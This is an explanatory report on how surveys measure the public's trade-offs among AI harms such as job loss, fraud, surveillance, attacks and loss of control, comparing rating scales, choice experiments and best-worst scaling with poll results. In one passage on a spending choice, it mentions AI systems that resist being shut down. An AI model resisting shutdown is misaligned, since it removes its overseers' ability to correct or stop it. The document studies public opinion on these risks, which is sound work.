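# Measuring What the Public Wants Traded Off Among Competing AI Risks

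## What a trade-off among AI risks is and what measuring one requires

A government official has £100 million a year to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) and has to divide it among five problems. Automation costs people their jobs. Criminals use AI for fraud and deepfakes (fake images, voices or videos of real people). Governments and companies use AI for surveillance. Attackers can use it to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Humans may lose control of AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. Spending more to fight fraud leaves less for the other problems, so faster progress against fraud means slower progress against something else.

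Analysts can help with part of this decision by estimating how many frauds another £10 million would prevent, or how many jobs it would save, though they can estimate some harms more confidently than others. They have no special authority on whether preventing a fraud is worth more than saving a job. That is a question about values, and one reason to put it to the public is that the public will live with the result. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) add, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, that people are more likely to comply with regulation that matches their preferences. Economists often infer what people value from what they buy, but people can't buy a smaller chance of losing control of AI. The official therefore has to rely on stated preferences, which researchers infer from answers to survey questions.

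The official needs a survey that measures a trade-off, or exchange rate, which is how much more of one harm a person would accept in return for a stated reduction in another. Most survey questions about AI don't measure this.

### Concern, rank, weight and exchange rate

Suppose a respondent, Ruth, says she is "very concerned" about all five harms. The official can conclude that she would probably welcome spending on any of them, but not how to divide the money. Answers that differ from harm to harm are more useful, but their meaning is uncertain. In their review of the survey literature, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out that questions about concern often leave open whether respondents should consider how likely a harm is, or only how bad it would be. If Ruth is "somewhat concerned" about loss of control, she may expect a mild nuisance,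 or she may expect a catastrophe but think it very unlikely. Such questions usually also leave open whether she is worried for herself or for society.

Now suppose Ruth ranks loss of control as the worst harm, followed by cyber or biological attacks, job loss, fraud and surveillance. Her ranking removes the ties and shows the official the order of her priorities, but not how much worse she considers each harm than the next. She may think job loss is ten times worse than fraud, or only barely worse, in which case a small difference in what the money can achieve should decide which of the two to spend it on.

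A weight shows how much more one risk matters to someone than another. If Ruth gives job loss 30 points out of 100 and fraud 15, job loss matters twice as much to her. But "job loss" might mean every job that AI will ever eliminate or the few thousand that a government programme could save, and Ruth has had to pick a meaning for herself. The official's spending will change each harm by some amount but abolish neither, and a weight on the harm as a whole doesn't measure how much that change matters to her.

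An exchange rate compares specific amounts of each harm. Suppose Ruth would accept one more job loss if that prevented at least 20 frauds. Analysts estimate that the next £10 million would prevent either 1,000 job losses or 40,000 frauds a year. At Ruth's rate, 40,000 frauds are worth 2,000 job losses, so she would want the money spent on preventing fraud, even though she ranks fraud below job loss and gives it half the weight. If her rate were 50 frauds to one job loss, 40,000 frauds would be worth only 800 job losses, and she would want the money spent on preventing job losses. Her concern, ranking and weights could be the same in both cases.

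An exchange rate holds only near the levels that the question describes. Ruth might accept one more job loss to prevent 20 frauds when unemployment is low, but refuse when it is high. (Decision analysts use the term swing weight for the relative value of moving a harm between two stated levels.) For a harm that may never happen, the question has to describe a reduction in its chance. The question about loss of control could be, "How many more job losses a year would you accept to lower the chance of losing control of AI this decade from 20 in 1,000 to 18 in 1,000?" That question is hard, and people may not have an answer to it before someone asks.

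Surveys of experts can leave a similar gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 272 specialists' judgements of how severe each risk is, who is vulnerable to it and who should take responsibility for it, but not how easily each risk could be reduced. An official who used the £100 million to address risks in order of severity could spend most of it where it would reduce risk least.

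### What arithmetic the answers permit

Researchers turn survey answers into numbers, but some arithmetic on those numbers is meaningless. The usual guide is a classification that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts scales by how far their numbers can be changed without losing information. Inches and centimetres record length equally well, so a conclusion about length should not depend on which of them a researcher uses. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states the resulting rule that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another.

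The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science* uses the standard example, the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10 without implying that the steps are equal. Importance labels are also ordinal. Suppose a survey codes "moderately important" as 3, "very important" as 4 and "extremely important" as 5. Three respondents rate fraud 4, 4 and 4, and rate loss of control 3, 3 and 5. Fraud has the higher mean, 4 against about 3.7. But the researcher could code "extremely important" as 10 without changing the order of the labels, and the mean for loss of control would then rise to about 5.3, above fraud. The medians would still be 4 for fraud and 3 for loss of control, which is why medians and percentiles are suitable for comparing ordinal ratings and means are not.

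Stevens did not want to outlaw averages of ordinal data, since psychologists had often got fruitful results from them, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that the classification itself ignores decades of development in data analysis. The scale types are perhaps most useful to the official as a check. If recoding one label reverses the order of fraud and loss of control, the difference in their means does not justify moving money.

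An interval scale adds equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary, as in Celsius temperature. Means and comparisons of differences are valid on such a scale, but ratios of scores are not. If surveillance scores 10, fraud 20 and loss of control 40, the gap between loss of control and fraud is twice the gap between fraud and surveillance. These scores do not show that loss of control matters four times as much as surveillance, because adding 20 to every score is legitimate and would change that ratio from four to two.

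A ratio scale also has a true zero, so its values support every kind of arithmetic. Temperature in kelvin, counts of frauds and sums of money are all measured on ratio scales. For example, £40 million is twice as much as £20 million.

An exchange rate compares two changes in value, so it requires only an interval scale of value, not a ratio scale with a point at which things have no value at all. Suppose Ruth's valuation of the state of the world could be scored at 50 today, 54 with 1,000 fewer job losses and 58 with 40,000 fewer frauds. The improvement in fraud is worth 8 points and the improvement in jobs 4, a ratio of two. If we double all the scores and add 30, they become 130, 138 and 146. The improvements are now worth 16 and 8 points, and the ratio is still two.

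### How choices reveal values

Nobody can read scores like these off a respondent directly. The random utility model is the standard way of inferring them from choices. It assumes that people choose the option they value most, and that the researcher sees only part of what makes them value it. In symbols:

U = V + error

U (for utility) is an option's value to the person choosing. V is the part of U that depends on what the researcher has recorded, such as the number of frauds and job losses under each programme. The error is the rest of U, which comes from influences such as a brother who lost his savings to a scam, a misread line or a passing mood.

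The error term can be interpreted in two ways, and the equation is the same under both. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, earlier psychologists took choice itself to be partly random. The economist Daniel McFadden instead treated people's choices as fully determined and attributed the uncertainty to the analyst's incomplete information. He later explained in Access Magazine that tastes vary across people, so as one option gets more expensive, more people reach the point at which they switch to another.

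To get from choices to numbers, the researcher has to assume something about how the errors vary. With the assumption that McFadden used, and with the unit of V set to match the typical size of the errors, the chance that someone chooses programme A over programme B is

P(A) = exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)]

If the two programmes have equal V, half the respondents choose each. If A's V is higher by 1, about 73% choose A, and if it is higher by 2, about 88% do. The researcher works backwards from the choices, so when 73% of a sample prefers the fraud programme to the jobs programme, the estimated gap in V is 1. V describes the group's typical tastes, and the tastes of an individual such as Ruth may differ a good deal.

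The method depends on people disagreeing or wavering. If every respondent chose the fraud programme, the researcher would learn that it is the better of the two, but not by how much. The size of the errors also sets the unit of measurement. Bored or confused respondents split their choices more evenly, so every gap in V looks smaller than it would in an attentive sample with the same underlying values. V therefore has neither a natural zero nor a natural unit. Changing the zero or the unit leaves the ratio of one gap to another unchanged, as it did when Ruth's scores were rescaled, and an exchange rate is such a ratio.

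### Five ways of asking

Researchers use five main methods to ask the public such questions. One is best-worst scaling, which market researchers often call MaxDiff. Another is the discrete choice experiment, a close relative of what political scientists call a conjoint experiment.

| Method | A question the official might ask | Kind of number returned |
|---|---|---|
| Likert importance scale | How important is it to reduce fraud and deepfakes, from "not important" to "extremely important"? | An ordered label for each harm, usually coded 1 to 5 |
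| Best-worst scaling | Of fraud, surveillance and job loss, which is the most important to reduce and which the least? (Repeated with other short lists) | A score for each harm relative to the others |
| Discrete choice experiment | Programme A leaves 100,000 frauds and 5,000 job losses a year. Programme B leaves 60,000 frauds and 6,000 job losses. Which do you choose? (Repeated with other figures) | An exchange rate, such as frauds per job loss |
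| Budget allocation | How would you divide £100 million among the five harms? | A share of the total for each harm |
| Contingent valuation | Would you pay £30 a year in extra tax for a programme that cuts frauds from 100,000 to 60,000 a year? | Willingness to pay: the most money a person would give up for the improvement |

Any of these methods will produce a number, even if the respondent had no view, so survey researchers apply several tests. Reliability is the degree to which the same people give the same answers when asked again, if nothing relevant has changed. Convergent validity is the degree to which different methods of measuring the same thing agree, such as whether a choice experiment and a willingness-to-pay question yield the same exchange rate. Predictive validity is the degree to which the answers predict what people later do, such as how they vote or what they pay for. Dreksler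 and colleagues found that the measures in general surveys about AI had mostly undergone little testing for reliability or validity. They also caution that knowing how concerned people are about AI does not yet reveal how they intend to vote.

### What polls about AI mostly ask

Polls about AI mostly ask for attitudes. One common type of question asks for an overall verdict, such as whether AI will do more good than harm. All five American surveys that Roser (2026) compares in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* include a question of this type. Another type asks how concerned the respondent is about each of several specific dangers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 73% expressed concern that AI could threaten human survival. Respondents can say they are concerned about every danger without having to choose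 among them. After reviewing such results, Dreksler and colleagues concluded that it was not yet possible to say with any confidence how people weigh AI risks against each other, because surveys differ too much in the risks they list, the questions they ask and the periods they cover.

Few surveys make respondents give anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg observe that most studies examine general attitudes towards AI's risks and benefits, and seldom concrete regulatory choices. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) likewise argues that measuring trade-off decisions would add something important to research on how the public perceives risk. The exceptions tend to present a different trade-off from the one the official faces. In Lundgren and Tallberg's own experiment, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between regulatory proposals that differed, among other things, in whether they favoured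 safety or innovation. Respondents could give up some innovation for safety in general, but not protection from one harm for more protection from another.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the official's problem. In that study, 746 people helped to draw up AI safety budgets in discussions that involved AI agents. The researchers had first tested written policy statements on simulated people, who accepted almost anything and reached agreement at the earliest possible round. Switching to a fixed budget, in which more for one priority means less for another, brought out more disagreement. Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that people agree easily when they don't have to give anything up. However, each budget covered four priorities within a single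 topic. The privacy budget covered consent to the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, data minimisation and personal ownership of data, so nobody had to take money away from privacy to spend it on fraud or lost jobs.

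## Importance and concern ratings

The most common way to measure public opinion on several AI risks is to ask people to rate how important or concerning each one is. Pollsters often use a grid, with a row for each risk and a column for each rating, such as "very important". AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, used such a grid in February to ask Americans how concerned they were about various threats to their country. It randomised the order of the rows and reversed the order of the ratings for half the sample, because position can affect the answers.

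Researchers usually summarise the answers as a top-two-box share or a mean. The top-two-box share is the percentage of people who chose either of the two highest labels, such as "extremely" or "very" important. The mean is the average of the labels' numerical codes. These measures can give different results. Suppose half of a sample calls fraud "extremely important" (5) and the other half calls it "moderately important" (3), while everyone calls job loss "very important" (4). Both harms have a mean of 4, but the top-two-box share is 50% for fraud and 100% for job loss.

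People can rate each item in a few seconds, by phone or online, without reading about hypothetical programmes, and researchers need little more than arithmetic to report the results. Researchers can also easily add ratings to a survey that includes harder tasks, as Lundgren and Tallberg did in their seven-country choice experiment. Pollsters can repeat a question for years if they keep the wording fixed. AP-NORC has asked Americans about 80 times since June 2017 whether their country is heading in the right or wrong direction, and the share answering "right" has ranged from 14% to 54%.

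### Two polls from September 2026

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults about AI between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that most adults also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy this highly. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

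The poll shows wider support for human control than for innovation, but it is much less useful for choosing between human control and workers. If exactly 80% of adults rated each of these highly, at least 60% rated both highly, because the 20% who didn't rate control highly and the 20% who didn't rate workers highly make up at most 40% of the sample. An official with £10 million to spend on either retraining people who lose their jobs or testing whether AI systems resist being shut down would know that most respondents rated both aims highly, but not which one they would prioritise.

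Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated controlling AI and protecting workers highly, but the parties might still divide sharply if the government could address only one.

In a Quinnipiac University Poll from the same month, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, with 38% "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned. The poll also asked respondents to choose which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse was the greater worry for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm.

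The forced question requires people who are very concerned about both dangers to put one first, and 61% of those who did so chose misuse. An official who saw only the 73% might have concluded that the public feared rogue AI most.

But the forced question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm, but the result shows only that more Americans chose misuse as the greater worry. The 52% who chose it might all have found the choice close, while the 33% who chose autonomous agents might all have thought agents ten times worse. The options also differ in breadth. Human misuse could cover fraud, surveillance, cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are most of the official's list, while autonomous agents correspond only to loss of control. If the official divided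 misuse into its parts, loss of control might well rank above each of them.

In another question in the poll, about 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The question gave no length for the delay, so the answers show that most people would accept some delay but not how much.

### Ceilings and identical answers

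Ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale when the items are all things that most people want, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. The ratings clustered this way in Zhang and Dafoe's early survey of 2,000 Americans, published in 2019. Each person rated how important it was to manage five of thirteen challenges, such as surveillance, cyberattacks and job loss, on a scale from 0 to 3. According to *Appendix C* of the report, the means ranged only from 2.47, for failures of critical AI systems, to 2.62, for data privacy. People may have thought that all thirteen mattered almost equally, or they may have had clear priorities that the scale couldn't record, since someone who has already given surveillance the top mark can't give data privacy a higher one.

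*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) used both ratings and forced choices, and provides some evidence of clear priorities. The study surveyed 743 Americans who matched the national census on age, race and other traits, 755 online gig workers and 175 people who work on AI. Participants rated how important values such as privacy and fairness were in a particular setting, for example a bank that uses AI to decide who will repay a loan. They also chose which of two conflicting values developers should put first. In the researchers' model of the ratings for the bank, the baselines were nearly equal, at 0.82 for privacy, 0.81 for fairness and 0.83 for performance, where 1 is the top of the scale. Yet in the forced choices across the study's four settings, a majority put privacy ahead of fairness, while the census-matched group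 split almost evenly between performance and fairness.

Some respondents give every row of a grid the same label to finish sooner. Their answers move all the means up or down together and add nothing to the comparison between harms. But a careful respondent who values everything equally produces the same pattern, so researchers look for other signs of inattention, such as speed. On a checklist of technologies in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people who finished faster than the median of 13 minutes ticked about 0.28 fewer boxes for each minute below it. Jakesch and colleagues warned anyone who tried to leave a page within three seconds, and dropped those who failed more than one attention check. This cut the census-matched sample by nearly a third, from 743 to 516, which may have made it less representative. Researchers have also compared ratings with quadratic voting, in which each extra vote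 for an issue uses more credits than the last, to discourage people from voting strongly for everything.

### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. This agreement bias mainly affects questions with answers from "totally disagree" to "totally agree", though "important" may be an equally easy answer when a pollster asks about preventing harm.

Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether they agreed with two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an AI arms race. These policies seem to conflict, but the answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). If people saw the policies as rivals, those who agreed with one would have tended to disagree with the other. Agreement bias could explain the lack of correlation, since people who agree with everything would offset those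 who saw a conflict. But many people may sincerely want both policies, as governments often do.

Reversing the wording is a better test. Suppose a sample is split in half, and 70% of one half agrees that the government should spend more on AI fraud, while 60% of the other half agrees that it should *not* spend more. If everyone answered according to the content, the two figures would total at most 100%, apart from sampling error. They total 130%, so at least 30% of people would apparently agree with either version.

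### Different uses of the same scale

One person reserves "extremely important" for emergencies and another uses it for anything that matters, so their ratings may differ because they use the words differently.

Ratings can differ more between groups of respondents than between risks. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people aged 73 and over rated biased hiring algorithms 0.44 points higher than otherwise similar people under 38 did. The gap between the highest and lowest mean ratings of the thirteen challenges was only 0.15. Older people may care more about unfair hiring, or they may give higher ratings in general.

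Jakesch and colleagues' data point more clearly towards the second kind of explanation, at least for differences between men and women. Women rated all seven values higher than men did. When values conflicted, however, women's choices differed significantly from men's in only one of five pairs, where women were more likely to put safety ahead of transparency. An official who saw only the ratings would learn almost nothing about which values women would give up for others.

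Comparisons between countries raise the same problem, with translation added. Zhang and Dafoe reproduce results from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, on whether AI and robots require careful management. In Denmark 91% of people agreed, and in Slovakia 90% did, but 66% of Danes "totally" agreed, compared with 46% of Slovaks. The ratings alone don't show whether Danes feel more strongly, Slovaks are more reluctant to choose an extreme label, or the label sounds stronger in Slovak.

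### Order effects

On a screen, some people choose the first acceptable label and stop reading. Over the phone, people may favor the last label the interviewer reads out because it is freshest in memory. The order of the items can matter too. Someone who has just rated the end of human control may find fraud trivial by comparison and rate it lower than if it had come first.

Researchers deal with this by varying the order. Pew Research Center (2025) ran a five-point scale forwards for some respondents and backwards for others, and recorded which version each person got so that analysts could measure the effect. If a preference for the first label raises the ratings in one half of the sample and lowers them in the other, it roughly cancels out in the average. Random order doesn't correct any individual's answers, though, so Ruth's rating of fraud still depends on what she rated just before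 it.

### Averages of labels

Importance labels are ordinal, and Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that averaging them as if they were evenly spaced is controversial. They defend doing so for their own scales, arguing that the steps are similar in size and that the scales have a zero point.

Whether the spacing matters depends on the pattern of answers. If fraud has a larger share of ratings than surveillance at or above every label except the lowest, it has the higher mean under any coding that keeps the labels in order. The ranking can change with the coding when one set of answers is more divided than the other, as in the Eurobarometer results. More Romanians than Italians "totally" agreed that AI and robots require careful management (42% against 40%), but more Romanians also disagreed (17% against 11%). If we leave out the people who answered "don't know" and code the four labels from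 1 to 4, Italy has the higher mean, 3.28 against 3.22. If we code "totally agree" as 10 instead of 4, Romania has the higher mean, 5.96 against 5.83.

A mean can also conceal a complete disagreement about priorities. In this invented example, Ruth and another respondent, Omar, rate the official's five harms from 1 to 5:

| Harm | Ruth | Omar | Mean | Share rating it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
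| Loss of control | 5 | 1 | 3 | 50% |
| Cyber or biological attacks | 4 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Job loss | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Fraud and deepfakes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| Surveillance | 1 | 5 | 3 | 50% |

Ruth would start with loss of control and Omar with surveillance, but the mean rating for every harm is 3, which makes the harms look equally important to them. Two people who rated everything 3 because they had no priorities would have produced the same means. The top-two-box share is no better, since job loss comes last on that measure although both of them rank it in the middle. The official needs to see how the ratings vary from person to person, which poll reports seldom show.

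### What people mean by "important"

Even if all of these problems were solved, and Ruth's "somewhat important" for loss of control meant the same as everyone else's, the official still wouldn't know why she chose it. She may have had either likelihood or severity in mind. She may also think loss of control would be a catastrophe that no government programme could prevent. Or she may think preventing it is the job of AI companies, and so rate it low as a government priority even though she cares about it a great deal.

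The reason for Ruth's rating matters because different reasons call for different responses. If she thinks loss of control is unlikely, better forecasts might change her rating. If she thinks trying to prevent it is hopeless, evidence that a £10 million programme would work might too. And if her rating already takes account of likelihood, an analyst who multiplies it by an estimate of likelihood counts likelihood twice.

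Zhang and Dafoe asked separately about the likelihood and impact of fifteen global risks, including AI, and their results show how far the two judgements can diverge. People rated weapons of mass destruction highest for impact but third-lowest for likelihood. They rated harm from AI as one of the two least likely risks and second-lowest for impact, though few people in 2019 had used anything like today's AI. The questionnaire, in *Appendix B*, described the AI risk as intended or unintended consequences that cause widespread harm to people, the economy and the environment, which could cover job loss, fraud and loss of control together.

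Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely each of the thirteen challenges was to affect large numbers of Americans, and multiplied the answer by the importance rating. Autonomous weapons came third for importance but fell to eleventh on the combined score, because people thought them less likely to affect Americans. Job loss rose from twelfth to sixth. Since the importance ratings were so close together, likelihood largely determined the combined order. The calculation assumes that respondents ignored likelihood when they rated importance and that a rating of 2 means twice the importance of a rating of 1, but either assumption could be wrong.

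A poll of 3,008 registered American voters in mid-2026 found an even wider gap between two measures of worry. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only about 2% did both. The title's "don't care" goes too far, because voters can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two. Some of these voters may have expected extinction long after the next election, and others may have thought that no politician could prevent it, but the two questions did not cover either possibility.

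### From principles to cases

If importance ratings capture what people want from policy, they should help predict how the same people judge particular uses of AI. Grassini, Taha Mamsheli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Potential for Harm and Privacy Are Top AI Ethics Concerns* with a representative sample of 300 British adults. Participants rated the importance of five principles (fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and avoiding harm) and judged how ethical six applications of AI were. They rated medical diagnosis the most ethical and autonomous weapons the least.

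Participants strongly endorsed all five principles, especially privacy and avoiding harm. But how important they considered a principle did not predict how they judged the matching application. People who rated privacy highly, for example, were not reliably harsher about an application that raised privacy concerns. Their general attitude to AI predicted their judgments better. Those who liked AI tended to rate all the applications as more ethical, though this tendency was weaker for weapons.

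Grassini and colleagues suggest that people weigh several concerns together when they judge a real case. That is plausible, and it would make it hard to derive spending decisions from a list of rated principles. Ceiling effects may also partly explain the result. If nearly everyone gives privacy a high rating, the ratings vary too little to predict much. A sample of 300 would also miss a weak relationship. The result is therefore better evidence against using these ratings to predict judgements of particular cases than against the idea that people's principles influence those judgements.

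### Levels, trends and corrections

Still, ratings can measure the overall level of concern, which purely relative methods can't. If every AI harm came to worry people twice as much, their rankings and the way they divide a fixed budget would stay the same, but their ratings would rise unless they were already at the top of the scale. An official deciding whether £100 million is enough, and not only how to divide it, would want to know about such a rise.

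Ratings and other simple questions are also good for tracking changes over time. Many of the biases above matter less here, because if people use "very concerned" as generously this year as last year, the bias cancels out when we subtract one year's figure from the other. In the autumn of 2025, AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that 41% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) found that this concern had grown by the following September. In March 2026, 64% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Yet the share who expected more harm than good in their own daily lives barely changed between March and September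 2026. An official could use such differences to see which worries are growing.

Some organisations now repeat their survey questions on a schedule. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the same core questions to about 1,300 Americans in February and March and to about 1,300 again in June and July. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs an annual survey. In its latest results (DSIT, 2026), 74% of people were concerned that AI might give them inaccurate information.

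Researchers can also correct for differences in how people use the scale. The simplest correction is to subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Someone who rates fraud 5 and surveillance 4, and someone else who rates them 3 and 2, both end up with +0.5 for fraud and −0.5 for surveillance. This removes the difference in how the two people use the scale, but it also removes any real difference in how worried they are overall. The adjusted scores no longer show the absolute level of concern, which was the reason for collecting ratings.

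Anchoring vignettes can preserve the level of concern. The survey asks everyone to rate the same short, invented case, such as a scam in which ten people lose £100 each. If Danes call this "very serious" and Slovaks call it "slightly serious", the researcher can use the difference to adjust their other ratings. The adjustment works only if both groups understand the case in the same way and each person applies the labels to invented and real cases alike. Statistical models can also estimate how much concern it takes for each person to move from one label to the next. If a person gives two harms the same rating, none of these corrections can show which one they would put first.

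## Best-worst scaling and paired comparisons

Officials faced this problem with food safety decades before they faced it with AI. Polls kept finding that the public was very concerned about food safety, but a government department couldn't tell from those polls how much the concern mattered in practice, or what people wanted the department to do. In 1992 the marketing researchers Adam Finn and Jordan Louviere proposed an inexpensive way around this. They measured concern about food safety relative to other public issues by asking people to pick the issues that concerned them most and least from a short list.

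Researchers now call this best-worst scaling (BWS). Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, explain that its inventors meant it to replace ratings such as Likert scales. Someone who would rate fraud, surveillance and job loss all "extremely important" can name only one of them as the most important. Respondents also have no rating labels to interpret, so it no longer matters whether Danes use "totally" more freely than Slovaks do.

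### Five lists of four

The official has five harms to compare, and could show each respondent five lists that each leave out one harm. Suppose Ruth picks the most and least important harm in every list, in line with the ranking she gave earlier:

| Harms in the list | Ruth's most important | Ruth's least important |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, job loss, fraud, surveillance | Attacks | Surveillance |
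| Loss of control, job loss, fraud, surveillance | Loss of control | Surveillance |
| Loss of control, attacks, fraud, surveillance | Loss of control | Surveillance |
| Loss of control, attacks, job loss, surveillance | Loss of control | Surveillance |
| Loss of control, attacks, job loss, fraud | Loss of control | Fraud |

Each harm appears in four lists, and each pair of harms appears together in three. This balance matters because a harm's chance of being picked depends on the other harms in the list. If fraud usually appeared with loss of control, and job loss with surveillance, job loss would be picked more often than fraud partly because it was listed with a harm that fewer people pick.

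Statisticians call such a plan a balanced incomplete block design. Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues (2024), in *User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems*, give two conditions for it. First, the number of items times the number of times each is shown must equal the number of lists times their length, which here is 5 × 4 on both sides. Second, every pair of items must appear together equally often. Fraud appears in four lists with three other harms in each, which makes 12 pairings, so it appears with each of the four other harms three times. The same design keeps longer surveys manageable. Fernholz and colleagues covered 11 items with 11 lists of five, in which every pair appeared together twice.

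The simplest score for a harm is the number of times a respondent picked it as most important minus the number of times she picked it as least important. Ruth's scores are:

- loss of control: 4 − 0 = 4
- cyber or biological attacks: 1 − 0 = 1
- job loss: 0 − 0 = 0
- fraud and deepfakes: 0 − 1 = −1
- surveillance: 0 − 4 = −4

The respondent's ten picks are enough to work out her whole ranking. Picking the top and bottom harms from a list of four settles the order of five of the six pairs. Only the order of the two middle harms remains open, and her picks from the other lists settle that.

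The sizes of Ruth's scores contain no information beyond her ranking, though. Anyone who answers from a fixed ranking will get 4, 1, 0, −1 and −4 from these lists. Loss of control would score three points higher than attacks whether Ruth thought it a hundred times worse or barely worse.

### From picks to values

Researchers infer the strength of preferences from how often people waver or disagree, as in the random utility model. With a large sample, they can add up everyone's scores for a harm and divide by the number of times it appeared. If 1,000 people see the five lists, fraud appears 4,000 times. If they pick it as most important 900 times and as least important 500 times, its score is (900 − 500) / 4,000, or 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1.

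Most researchers also fit a logit model, which extends the earlier formula for two programmes to a longer list:

P(fraud is picked as most important) = exp(V_fraud) / [sum of exp(V) for every harm in the list]

Suppose fraud has a V of 0.69 and the other three harms in the list each have a V of 0. Since exp(0.69) is about 2 and exp(0) is 1, the chance that someone picks fraud is 2 / (2 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 40%, against 20% for each of the others. A gap of 0.69 in V therefore means that people choose one harm about twice as often as another from the same list, and a gap of 1.39 means about four times as often.

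To predict which harm people will pick as least important, the usual model reverses the sign of every V. Fraud then has about a 14% chance of being picked, half the chance of each of the others (about 29%). Versions of the model differ in how they assume people reach their two answers. In one, people look for the pair of items that lie furthest apart, hence the name MaxDiff (maximum difference). In another, they choose the best item first and then the worst of the rest. Von Huben, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Stakeholder preferences for attributes of digital health technologies to consider in health service funding*, applied the second version to the choices of 1,251 people in four countries. The results changed little when they assumed instead that people had chosen the worst item first.

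A harm chosen twice as often as another is not necessarily twice as important to respondents, because the choices also depend on how carefully people answer. If the same people paid closer attention and their errors halved, the gap of 0.69 would double to about 1.39, and they would choose fraud four times as often as each of the other harms, even though their priorities hadn't changed. Published scores can hide this because researchers tend to convert V to a scale that is easier to read. Von Huben and colleagues set the least important attribute at 0 and the most important at 100, then gave priority to any attribute that scored above 50 in at least one group of respondents. They described this cut-off as arbitrary. An attribute that scored 0 ranked last, but respondents may still have valued it highly.

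Averages of forced choices can also hide disagreement. Omar, whose priorities are the reverse of Ruth's, would score −4 for loss of control and 4 for surveillance, so their average score would again be the same for every harm. Researchers can detect such disagreement with a mixed logit model, which estimates how widely values vary between people, or a latent class model, which sorts people into groups with similar priorities. Von Huben and colleagues found three such groups. One put the privacy of patients' information first. Another had similar scores for all 24 attributes, which could mean that its members valued them all equally or picked at random.

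### What best-worst studies have found about AI

Nobody appears to have published a best-worst study of AI harms. The closest work compares principles for AI or features that people want AI to have.

Fernholz and colleagues chose the method because people may easily call every ethical principle most important. The British adults surveyed by Grassini and colleagues, for example, endorsed all five principles they were shown. In 2021, Fernholz's team assigned people in Germany to read about one of four uses of AI: hiring, predicting crime, driving cars or delivering goods in hospitals. Each person then worked through the 11 lists. Of the 457 people who started, 225 finished. The team recruited participants through universities and social networks such as LinkedIn, so the sample was unlikely to represent the German public. The half who completed all 22 questions about ethical principles may also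 have been unusually interested in the subject.

Their preparation also shows how much can depend on an item's wording. For the principle of responsibility, they began with statements about audits, reliability, accountability and human control over AI's decisions. But the item respondents saw was that companies that sell and install AI systems should bear the consequences of mistakes. Someone who picked it as most important was asking for liability, and may have had no view about human control. The official would face the same difficulty in reducing "loss of control" to one line.

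In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared harms for a different purpose, testing messages about AI risks on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise the public. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to do so, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. One of their explanations is that people avoid reminders of death. If that's right, someone could turn away from a message about extinction and still want the government to spend money preventing it.

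The best evidence on whether best-worst answers stay stable over time comes from healthcare. Vo, Woode and Chen (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling*, surveyed members of the Australian public twice, six months apart, on the importance of 20 attributes of AI in healthcare. In both surveys, the most important attributes included not causing harm, being accurate and keeping data private. The least important included promoting innovation, letting industry regulate itself and knowing who had funded an AI system. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between the two surveys, indicated good reliability for the full sample and for subgroups.

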